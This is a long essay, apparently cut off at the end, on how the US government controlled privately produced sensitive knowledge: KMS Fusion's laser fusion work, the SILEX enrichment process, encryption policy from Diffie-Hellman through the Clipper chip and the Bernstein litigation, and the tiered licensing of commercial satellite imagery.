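The government's weapons laboratories had been working on laser fusion for years. *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024), a fusion physicist's history of the field, dates the central idea to 1961, when John Nuckolls of the Livermore laboratory in California predicted that a laser could compress a drop of fusion fuel to extremely high density. By 1963 Livermore was running secret experiments with a 12-beam laser. James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused Brueckner of stealing the laboratories'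 ideas.

Brueckner replied that he had not known about this work, but he accepted that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had probably influenced his designs. Such influence is a less serious charge than theft, but it is hard to rule out. Secrecy made the dispute very difficult to settle, because Brueckner could not have checked whether he was repeating secret research, and the laboratories could not easily have proved that they came first without revealing that research.

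Secrecy also gave the laboratories an advantage in publishing. In 1972 the Commission declassified some main principles of laser fusion, and that September Nuckolls and his colleagues described laser compression in the journal *Nature*. Nobody had warned Brueckner, who was upset to see others publish what he had been forbidden to say. His own patent applications had apparently contributed to the declassification. Inverse, drawing on Wellerstein's research, reports that they led to the release of Nuckolls's early work.

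Brueckner gained little from the patents. He applied for one on fuel pellets in July 1970, but the Patent Office did not grant it until October 1981. By then he had long since left the company, which owned the rights. Wellerstein thought the government had released at most about half a dozen of the KMS patents.

### The neutrons of 1974

KMS Fusion was able to raise money and hire despite the secrecy. The British company Burmah Oil invested, and Siegel contributed his own money. KMS Fusion employed about 40 scientists, built a large glass laser and learned to make tiny hollow glass spheres to hold the fuel. So many people asked to join that Brueckner turned many away.

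On 13 May 1974 the company announced that it had compressed pellets with a laser and detected neutrons that it believed came from fusion, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). Livermore announced neutrons from its own laser a few months later, Mehlhorn writes. A private company working under government secrecy rules had reached an important result before a much richer government laboratory. Brueckner recalled that a group from Livermore came to inspect the work and was amazed.

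It was still far from a power station. The company's early calculations had suggested that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite the fuel. Brueckner later said this was too low by a factor of a thousand, because real pellets did not collapse as evenly as the simulated ones. Livermore's National Ignition Facility achieved ignition in 2022 with a laser in the megajoule range. Brueckner returned to his university in 1974, and Siegel fell fatally ill while testifying to Congress in March 1975.

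More openness might have let outside physicists find the error sooner. But Livermore had more money and full access to the secret research, and its leaders had still predicted that by about 1973 laser fusion would produce as much energy as it used. The physics was probably a much greater obstacle to KMS than the Commission was.

The company survived by working for the government. An official advisory panel reported in January 1975 that laser fusion deserved broader support, including industry participation, according to LLE's *Special Atomic Energy Commission*, a history page from the University of Rochester's laser laboratory. KMS received a federal contract in 1976 for experiments and making fuel targets. From then on it was producing information for the government, so officials no longer needed the born secret doctrine to control most of what it did. Congress's auditors found in the GAO's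 *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) that KMS had met its obligations and made several unique contributions to target making. KMS closed in 1993 after losing the contract to other companies.

### The 1972 notice

Laser fusion was one company's project, and the company's founders had told the Commission about it themselves. The Commission could not count on people working on isotope separation to do the same. In 1972 it published a notice instructing "any person" working on separation methods to tell the Commission once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification and reporting. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, learned of the notice from Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then head of classification at the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's secrecy powers. He said the department had a long history of approaching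 private researchers whose work might need review.

The notice dealt with a weakness in the born secret doctrine. Officials cannot protect a discovery they have never heard of, and an inventor may not realize that it is secret. Because the notice asked people to report a working process, the Commission also did not have to monitor every preliminary idea. It still depended on inventors knowing about it and choosing to comply.

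The Commission also gave companies commercial reasons to cooperate. Under rules that took effect in May 1973, it offered them access to secret data on isotope separation in return for 3 percent of the gross revenues of any resulting commercial plant (Atomic Energy Commission, 1973). By August 1974, officials were discussing the patent and data terms on which companies might build demonstration centrifuge plants (*Request for Proposals for Demonstration Centrifuge Enrichment Facilities*, 1974), although ten years earlier the staff had wanted to deny companies access to the government's centrifuge data.

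### SILEX

The best-documented use of the doctrine on a private invention concerns a uranium enrichment process that Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing in 1992. Silex stands for "separation of isotopes by laser excitation". Pulsed lasers excite molecules of uranium hexafluoride gas that contain uranium-235 and leave most of the others alone, so the two can be separated. In 1996, USEC, an American enrichment company then owned by the government, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process. The government sold USEC to private investors in 1998.

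On 26 June 2001 the US government published the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). The notice, only a few sentences long, announced that the secretary of energy had classified privately generated information about "certain elements" of the process as Restricted Data, without identifying them. The existence of SILEX and its general principle remained public. A scientist at Los Alamos later published an unclassified paper on how well the process might separate uranium.

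The department had to announce the decision under a rule it adopted in 1998, after public interest groups criticized the idea of classifying private information. The rule allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary to classify such information, in writing and with public notice. Secrecy News, in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), reported that SILEX was the first case announced in this way. An official described the process as "non-adversarial" and said that the owners would not contest it. No court therefore considered whether the government could constitutionally classify private information in this way.

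The Australian origin of SILEX created a further difficulty. The Department of Energy's *Annual Report on the Restricted Data Program* (2001) explains that the Atomic Energy Act prohibits exchanges of Restricted Data with another country unless the two governments have first made an agreement for cooperation. Without one, American engineers who improved the process could not have shared secret details with the Australian company that had invented it. The US government also could not directly impose American classification in Australia, so it needed the Australian government to protect the information there. President Clinton wrote to Congress about SILEX and nuclear cooperation with Australia in 1999, well before the classification notice.

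The Federation of American Scientists, in *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*, called SILEX the only known case in which the Act was used to classify privately generated information. Secrecy News repeated the claim and then corrected it. Weston-Dawkes remembered at least one other case, involving a technology similar to atomic vapor laser isotope separation, which uses lasers on uranium vapor. Bryan Siebert, who had held the post before him, recalled that the government had also considered some of KMS Fusion's technology classified, long before SILEX.

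The mistake is understandable, because officials did not have to announce such decisions before 1998. SILEX is the first case with a public notice under the 1998 rule, and nobody outside the government can be sure how many earlier cases there were.

### What the secrecy cost and gained

Laser fusion shows the drawbacks of secrecy most clearly. The 1972 declassification left out Livermore's preferred method, in which lasers heat the inside of a small container and the resulting X-rays compress the fuel. This method compresses the fuel more evenly than shining lasers directly on the pellet, but it also more closely resembles a hydrogen bomb. So for the next two decades, Livermore scientists could describe their progress only in general terms.

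In December 1993 the Energy Department decided to declassify parts of the programme, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Mehlhorn dates the declassification of the X-ray method to 1992. When it announced the change, the department noted that much of the work foreign researchers were publishing repeated earlier American results that had never been made public. Foreign scientists had therefore spent time and money rediscovering these results, which served the purpose of secrecy if the aim was to delay them. But they also received the public credit, and American scientists could not openly discuss or build on their own findings.

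The case for secrecy was that other countries could learn about hydrogen bombs from laser fusion. This argument was reasonable in 1969, when the basic method of compressing the fuel was still secret. It weakened after *The Progressive* published Morland's article in 1979, and again once foreign laboratories were doing similar experiments. No public evidence shows how much the secrecy delayed any country's weapons programme.

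Secrecy is easier to justify for enrichment than for laser fusion, because a working enrichment process would help a country obtain bomb material. In 1995 the Department of Energy began its first comprehensive review of nuclear classification policy since 1946. The department reported that much of the technology for producing bomb material was by then widely available, and that only a few items, such as key features of enrichment technology, still needed protection.

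Secrecy about enrichment also harms the owner less than many other kinds of secrecy do. A power company can use enriched uranium without knowing how it was made, so the supplier can keep the method secret and still sell the product. The restrictions also help keep the method from competitors. This may be one reason the owners of SILEX accepted classification without resisting. Brueckner had much more to lose, because he wanted patents and scientific credit for a process that was years from earning anything.

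## Encryption, where private and academic researchers caught up with the state

The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear information secret no matter who produces it, but Congress never passed a similar law for encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. It had little reason to until the 1970s, because governments were almost the only serious users and many of the leading American experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. When university researchers and companies began doing comparable work, officials had to rely on patent law, export rules and persuasion.

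### How public-key encryption works

In older encryption systems, the sender scrambles a message with a secret key and the receiver unscrambles it with the same key, so they must share the key in advance. A government can send the key by courier, but strangers who want to do business over a computer network usually have no safe way to share one.

Public-key encryption gives each person two keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message to its owner, but only the private key, which the owner never shares, can unscramble the message.

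The best-known version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It works because computers can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but would take impossibly long to recover them from the product. Suppose a user picks the primes 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. To send her the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9. The user raises 9 to the power of her private number, 7, divides the result by 55 and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper would have to split 55 into 5 and 11 to work out the 7. That is easy with such small numbers, so real users need primes more than a hundred digits long.

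### The same discovery, twice

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in theory. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a variant of RSA in 1973, according to Columbia University's *NSAM 160*, and a few months later Malcolm Williamson found a second method. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption, along with the method that Williamson had found. The MIT group followed with RSA in 1977. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says that Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute, the NSA also accepted that they had not seen classified material. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977,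 the MIT group received 7,000 requests for its technical report.

Britain lost its exclusive knowledge through independent discovery, not a leak. Secrecy rules bound Ellis and his colleagues but not a professor in California who had never heard of them. GCHQ could hardly have asked Stanford to stop without revealing that there was something to find. Britain had the technique about three years before it was first published, but secrecy denied its discoverers credit for much longer. Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before GCHQ began to release the papers. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977, claimed that his agency had known the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but offered no evidence.

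Publication also did more to spread encryption than it had done to spread the bomb, because a programmer who read about RSA could implement it with only a computer, while a student with a bomb design still needed plutonium.

### Federal grants and a federal standard

Public money funded much of the academic work. The National Science Foundation, the civilian agency that funds university research, supported Hellman and shared the cost of the RSA work with the Office of Naval Research, according to the NSA's internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson 1998). In April 1977 two NSA officials visited John Pasta, who ran the foundation's computer research division. Pasta let the NSA comment on the technical merits of grant proposals but refused to give it control over grants, because he thought academic freedom was at stake.

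The NSA had reviewed and approved Rivest's application. According to another internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Inman later got the Office of Naval Research to promise to coordinate such grants with the NSA. When Adleman applied to the foundation in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work instead. He protested, fearing that his work would be classified, and eventually got his grant from the foundation.

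Unlike in the nuclear programme, public funding did not give the state control over encryption research, because the terms of the foundation's grants left researchers free to publish. The foundation wanted to preserve that freedom.

The NSA had more influence over technical standards. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked industry for a cipher to protect unclassified computer data. IBM was already developing one, partly because Lloyds Bank in London had asked in 1971 about securing its cash dispensers. The NSA gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on what became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

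The main dispute was over the key's length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. Academic critics thought an attacker could break the cipher for about $9 million, which a government could afford but few criminals could. DES became official in July 1977. In 1979, Inman publicly called the charge of tampering with it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs considers this denial misleading at best, given what the declassified records show about the key.

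### The 1977 letter

That month Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that had published Hellman's papers. The society was about to hold a conference at Cornell University where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that publishing articles on encryption might break the arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

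Meyer wrote the letter on plain paper and did not mention his employer. According to Johnson, Meyer had argued inside the NSA for using the export rules this way and then acted on his own. *Science* magazine soon found out where he worked and accused the agency of harassing scientists. Meyer had written the letter on almost the same day Inman took over, so Inman began his job with a public scandal.

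Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz concluded that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented publication. A prosecutor might call a public talk an arms export, but a court might well reject that argument on free speech grounds. Schwartz told Hellman that Stanford would defend him if he were prosecuted, but that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself.

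Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present their own work. After talking to their families, they agreed to let Hellman, who had a secure job, speak for them. He gave the talk on 10 October 1977 with both students beside him on stage, and the government did nothing. A credible threat might have silenced them, but nobody in authority had been willing to make one officially.

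### The 1978 secrecy orders

The government did have clear legal power over patent applications. In 1978 the Patent Office issued a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He faced prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) says the office gave no reason for the order and did not say how long it would last or whether he could appeal. Davida's patent acknowledged a National Science Foundation grant, so here too one part of the government was trying to suppress work that another had funded.

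The other order went to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who planned to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler. A declassified NSA article, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, describes how the agency reached its decision. Neither the NSA's research directorate nor the staff who protected American communications thought the scrambler should be secret. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, said the device used well-known techniques cleverly and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The code-breakers disagreed. Inman decided to err on the side of national security and asked for the order.

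The government withdrew both orders within months, after Davida and Nicolai's Seattle group protested publicly. It lifted Davida's in June 1978. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington complained that Nicolai's group had never had a hearing. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the Patent Office rescinded the group's order on 11 October, after the NSA said the danger was "less severe than originally perceived". Inventors generally have a year to file abroad while keeping their original filing date, and Nicolai had filed on 20 October 1977. If the order had lasted another ten days, the group could have lost most of its foreign patent rights.

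No court ruled on either order. The government backed down because of publicity and doubts among its own experts, so the episode mainly shows that using the power on encryption was politically damaging.

### Voluntary review

Inman next had his lawyers draft a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive encryption research for up to five years, with prison terms for violators, something like a temporary version of Restricted Data. Johnson found no evidence that anyone seriously considered the bill. Congress and the Carter White House wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research, and President Carter had just given the Commerce Department a role in encryption for unclassified information.

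Inman also met with his critics. At the University of California, Berkeley, he made no progress with hostile faculty members for an hour, until the vice chancellor asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger. The two sides then began to discuss a compromise. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Inman acknowledged the claims of academic freedom but argued that the government might sometimes have to restrict very sensitive work.

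The result was a review system run with the help of the American Council on Education, a university association. Before publishing, researchers could send their papers to a five-member board on which the NSA held a minority of seats. Hellman voted for the plan and Davida opposed it. The board asked for few changes. Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, thanked the NSA for helping to lift a secrecy order on one of his patent applications.

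The system ran for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as uses for encryption multiplied. It resembled the committee that Gregory Breit ran for fission papers in 1940, but Breit's physicists shared a fear of Germany, and their results did not yet have a commercial market. The encryption board also never had to persuade a researcher to give up a major discovery, so its smooth running is weak evidence that voluntary restraint would have held when much was at stake.

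### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s companies could build strong encryption into cheap telephones and computers. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone scrambler that used DES, and officials worried that criminals would buy it. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. It used a secret NSA cipher, Skipjack, whose 80-bit key made it much stronger than DES, but the government would be able to unscramble the calls.

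It would do this through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the manufacturer split into two halves. One half went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the renamed Bureau of Standards, and the other to an office of the Treasury. Before each conversation the chip sent a 128-bit block of data containing three things:

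- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits); and
- a checksum, a short number that let the receiving chip check that the block was genuine (16 bits).

Police with a court order could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the permanent key, and use them to recover the key for the conversation. A receiving chip would not work if the checksum was wrong, which was supposed to stop people from removing the block.

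In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to a chip until it accepted one. With Blaze's test card, this took about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip would then unscramble the message normally, but the block would give police nothing useful. The delay made the trick impractical for phone calls but not for email. A longer checksum would have made the trick much harder.

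The larger obstacle was that customers had little reason to want the chip. The government said its use would be voluntary, and few buyers outside government chose a product whose keys officials held. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy it. Police also could not stop anyone from encrypting a message with other software before sending it through a Clipper device. The administration later tried several versions of key escrow in which private companies held the keys, but none became a general standard.

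### Short keys for export

Export rules had more effect, because American software companies wanted to sell abroad. Encryption was on the US Munitions List, so the State Department licensed its export, as it did for weapons, with advice from the NSA. In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports of mass-market software quickly if the software used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, 1/65,536 as many as a DES key.

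Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in about eight days using spare time on his institutions' computers. An intelligence agency could presumably have done it much faster. From 1996, the export version of IBM's Lotus Notes had 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them, which left the agency with only 40 bits to guess.

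The rules were much less effective against individuals. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for several years before the government dropped the case in 1996. Because the rules treated printed text more leniently than computer files, his supporters also published the source code as a book, which people overseas could scan to run the program.

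### Bernstein and source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he designed an encryption method called Snuffle. The regulations controlled encryption software but not hash functions, which turn an input into a short fixed-length number and have many uses besides secrecy. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd because a programmer could easily build an encryption program from a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. He wanted to publish an academic paper, fewer than four printed pages of source code, and instructions in English that explained the code step by step.

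He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for all three. It said that the paper was exempt only after he had sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. In December she held that the arms regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint on encryption software. That month President Clinton transferred regulation of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued its own rules. Patel struck those down too in 1997, but her order remained on hold while the government appealed.

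*Bernstein v. USDOJ*, a Ninth Circuit appeals court decision of 6 May 1999, describes how strict the new rules were. Posting encryption source code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from accessing it. For other software, the Commerce Department made exceptions for published work, fundamental research and products already available from foreign suppliers. It allowed none of these exceptions for encryption software, although an author could still export the same code in a printed book.

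The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, rather than any idea it expressed. Two of the three judges disagreed. They found that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to test. People write source code to be read, and another program must translate it before a computer can run it. The majority also thought the government's argument would allow too much regulation, because almost any instruction, such as a spoken command to a computer, might one day control a machine.

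After deciding that source code could be speech, the judges considered the licensing system. Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific test to apply. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The majority held that a system with so much discretion and so few safeguards was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

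The decision was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The judges did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code as well as source code. They also left open whether the government could stop a publication that directly and immediately endangered the country, because the government had not claimed that Snuffle did. The dissenting judge accepted that source code can be expressive, but thought that exchanging it was mostly conduct and that Bernstein should not be able to challenge the rules as a whole.

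On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government had asked for the rehearing, according to *Press Releases* (1999) from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed Bernstein. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and the case went back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

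Neither court's reasoning therefore binds other judges. An appeals court's withdrawn opinion has no force as precedent, and Patel's rulings, like the order against *The Progressive*, came from a single trial judge. Lawyers can still cite both in their arguments. In a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. That decision binds federal trial courts in four states, but the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the export rules were valid.

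### Why the rules loosened

The government relaxed its export rules in stages. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. That September the administration announced that it would drop the key-recovery condition. A year later it announced a much larger change, which took effect in January 2000. Companies could now sell retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. People who made their source code freely available mostly had only to tell the government where they had posted it.

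Commercial demand was probably the main reason the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. Online shopping and banking needed encryption that customers trusted, and software companies did not want to maintain a weaker product for foreigners. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives were sponsoring a bill to relax the controls.

Companies could also point to foreign availability, meaning how easily buyers can get a controlled product from suppliers abroad. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries, though he does not say how many were American. From 1995 two Australian programmers gave away software that added full-strength encryption to web connections. American licensing rules could not stop foreign customers from using it, so the controls increasingly cost American companies sales without keeping strong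 encryption from the people the NSA worried about.

The litigation made waiting riskier for the government. In May 1999, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* predicted that the Bernstein ruling, if it survived, would force the administration and Congress to rethink their whole approach. The White House announced its new policy four months later, while the ruling still stood. But the relaxation had begun before the appeals court ruled, and Bernstein's case concerned source code, whereas the largest commercial gains came from finished products. The lawsuit more plausibly explains why the new rules treated published source code so generously than why the government relaxed controls overall.

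Part of the NSA had also changed its mind. The agency supported looser export rules in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). Its officials had long disagreed about whether reading other countries' messages mattered more than protecting American ones, and by then more American business depended on computer networks.

### What the controls gained and cost

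The security agencies had a serious reason to want controls, because they learned a great deal from foreign governments' messages and any government could make its messages unreadable almost overnight by buying a good cipher. Inman warned in 1979, in a passage that MIT CSAIL reproduces, that unrestrained public discussion would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence from signals. NSA staff who worked on foreign codes worried especially that poorer countries would start to buy better equipment. A State Department official told the court in Bernstein's case that terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption too.

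The losses were smaller than Inman had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected, even after good products were available. Hellman added that people who did use it often made mistakes that let an agency read their messages. The controls may have slowed adoption by keeping strong encryption out of the programs most people already had. Inman, however, said adoption was slow because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption. If he was right, the agencies would have kept much of their access even without the controls.

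For web browsers, the delay lasted about five years, from the first encrypted browsers in the mid-1990s to the new rules of 2000. That was long enough to help an agency collecting ordinary traffic, although a determined foreign government could have written its own software at any time. The public record does not show what intelligence the NSA gained in those years, so nobody outside government can fully weigh the delay's benefits against its drawbacks.

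Some of the harm appeared much later. Inman came to worry about protecting private computers as much as Hellman had in the 1970s, and cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could supply encryption that protected companies as well as the government.

The weak export ciphers also stayed in use long after the rules changed. Engineers had built them into the standard for secure web connections, and many website operators never switched them off. In March 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack that let someone who controlled part of the network trick a browser and a website into using a 512-bit export-grade RSA key. The attacker could then find the private key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates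 still accepted such keys, including the NSA's own public site. Two similar attacks, Logjam in 2015 and DROWN in 2016, exploited other remnants of the export rules. By then, the weakness that officials had intended for foreigners in the 1990s was exposing Americans too.

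## Commercial satellite imagery, licensed by what others can sell

Anyone with a cheap computer could copy encryption software, but a company needs satellites, rockets and ground stations to photograph the Earth from orbit, so a government can easily find it and require it to hold a licence. The United States has licensed private imaging satellites since the 1990s. Foreign availability, which officials had refused to consider for encryption software, became the legal test for how tightly the government restricts these satellites.

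### From spy satellites to a private market

In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from Corona, a secret satellite programme that photographed the Soviet Union. Officials guarded the satellites' abilities as closely as the pictures, because a rival who knew what a satellite could see and when it would pass overhead could hide things from it. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviet Union a manual for a newer satellite, the KH-11. Before then, Soviet forces had reportedly left equipment uncovered when the KH-11 passed over because they did not realize it took pictures. The government did not acknowledge the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, until September 1992.

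By then foreign suppliers were selling fairly sharp pictures. Resolution, the usual measure of sharpness, is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. France's SPOT satellite, launched in 1986, offered 10-metre resolution, and in 1992 Russia began selling 2-metre pictures from its military satellites.

Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in October 1992, allowing American companies to compete. Since then every US operator has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. In March 1994 President Clinton set out a policy for applying the Act, under which officials would normally favour an application if customers could already buy comparable images on the world market, or would soon be able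 to. In exchange, companies had to accept that the government could restrict their imaging in a crisis.

### Limits on sharpness

Officials at first relied mainly on resolution limits. Ikonos, the first American commercial satellite to take high-resolution images, went into orbit in September 1999, and its images were sold at a resolution of 100 centimetres. In late 2000 the government began to license 50-centimetre systems. That limit soon held companies back. GeoEye launched a satellite in 2008 that could take images at 41 centimetres, but the company had to coarsen them to 50 for most customers outside the US government.

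In June 2014 the Commerce Department let another company, DigitalGlobe, sell images at 40 centimetres immediately, and at 25 centimetres once its next satellite had been working for six months. The new satellite's best resolution was 31 centimetres, so for the first time in years the law allowed sharper images than the company could take. New rules in 2020 removed most of the remaining limits on resolution, according to the department's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*.

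In 1996 Congress set a separate limit for Israel, barring American companies from selling images of it that were sharper than those available from other commercial sources. For more than 20 years officials set the limit at a resolution of 200 centimetres, which in practice blurred the West Bank and Gaza too. They kept it there well after Airbus, the European aerospace company, had begun selling much sharper images of the same places, and changed it to 40 centimetres only in 2020. The law's test of foreign availability therefore had little effect until officials updated the limit.

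### Orders to stop, and a contract instead

American licences also let the government order a company to stop photographing an area or to withhold the pictures, a power usually called shutter control. CJR argues that this largely avoids the constitutional problem of prior restraint, because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a news publisher. No court has tested that argument, because the government has never formally used the power.

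The U.S. government came closest to ordering a company to withhold satellite images in October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. Instead of trying an order, the Defense Department's mapping agency paid the company about $1.9 million for the first month of exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of the area. The company could not sell the pictures to anyone else without permission, and news organizations had no order to challenge.

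Buying exclusive rights was cheap because the government had to deal with only one seller. A second American company launched a sharper satellite, QuickBird, the same month, and every new supplier made it more expensive to buy up the whole market. A foreign supplier might also refuse to sell exclusive rights at any price.

### The 2020 licensing rule

*Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, sorts each proposed satellite system into one of three tiers. The Commerce Department assigns the tier after consulting the Defense and State departments, which can appeal the decision.

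| Tier | Who already offers comparable data | Main extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier without a US licence, such as a foreign company | None |
| 2 | Only companies with US licences | Must obey orders to limit imaging; needs an owner's consent to take detailed pictures of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary ones that the Defense or State department requests |

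Two definitions largely determine the result. Data are "available" only if someone other than a government can readily and consistently obtain them. Images that a Chinese company sells openly therefore count, unlike those from a Chinese military satellite. Data are "substantially the same" if a buyer would accept one set in place of the other. To judge this, officials consider the resolution, how often and at what time of day the satellite passes over, and any limits that foreign governments impose.

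Companies in every tier must obey the limit on images of Israel and allow inspections at 48 hours' notice. But officials can issue stop-imaging orders, which the rule calls limited-operations directives, only to companies in Tiers 2 and 3. These companies must always be ready to comply, which includes being able to encrypt their satellite links with keys of at least 256 bits.

The rule also limits officials' discretion. They cannot add new conditions to an existing licence on their own initiative, and they must presume that an applicant will obey the law unless they have specific, credible evidence otherwise. They have 60 days to decide on an application, down from 120 under the old rules, as SpaceNews reported.

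### Sorting a 15-centimetre satellite

Suppose an American company wants to launch a satellite that takes daylight colour pictures at a resolution of 15 centimetres, and no other company sells anything sharper than 30. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 90 pixels at 30 centimetres and 360 at 15. A customer who needs to tell one model of car from another would probably not accept the coarser picture, so the Commerce Department would put the satellite in Tier 3.

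The Defense and State departments would then have 21 days to request temporary conditions. Suppose the Defense Department wanted the company to hold every picture sharper than 30 centimetres for 24 hours before selling it. The Commerce Department would have to consider whether the risk was "specific and compelling", whether the delay would reduce it, and whether a less restrictive condition would be enough. But it would have to accept the Defense Department's findings on these points as final.

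The delay could last up to a year after the company first supplied data good enough to show what the satellite could do. Officials could extend it twice, by up to a year each time. After those three years, only the secretary of defense or the secretary of state could request another extension, and neither could delegate the decision.

If another American company began selling equivalent pictures in the meantime, the satellite would move to Tier 2. The 24-hour delay would end, but the government could still order the company to stop imaging an area. If a French or Chinese company began selling them, the satellite would move to Tier 1 and the company would no longer be subject to those orders either. An American company can therefore face fewer restrictions when a foreign competitor catches up with it. If the foreign supplier later went out of business, officials could not move the satellite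 back up unless the company requested a licence change that put it in a higher tier.

In August 2023 the Commerce Department removed 39 of the temporary conditions on Tier 3 licences. Several of these conditions had restricted radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night.

### Ukraine and Gaza

In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid to Ukraine, the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified images that Washington had bought from American companies. The government ordered this restriction as the customer that had paid for the images, so it did not need its licensing powers.

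Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, delayed the release of its Gaza images by 30 days during the war that ran from October 2023 to the ceasefire of October 2025, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Public accounts treat this as the company's own policy. Nathaniel Raymond, director of Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that such restrictions were "business as usual" and that the change in 2026 was that the public found out.

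### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. Within days, news organizations were using commercial satellite images to show damage at US bases, and to show that an American strike had probably hit a school in Minab, killing 175 people.

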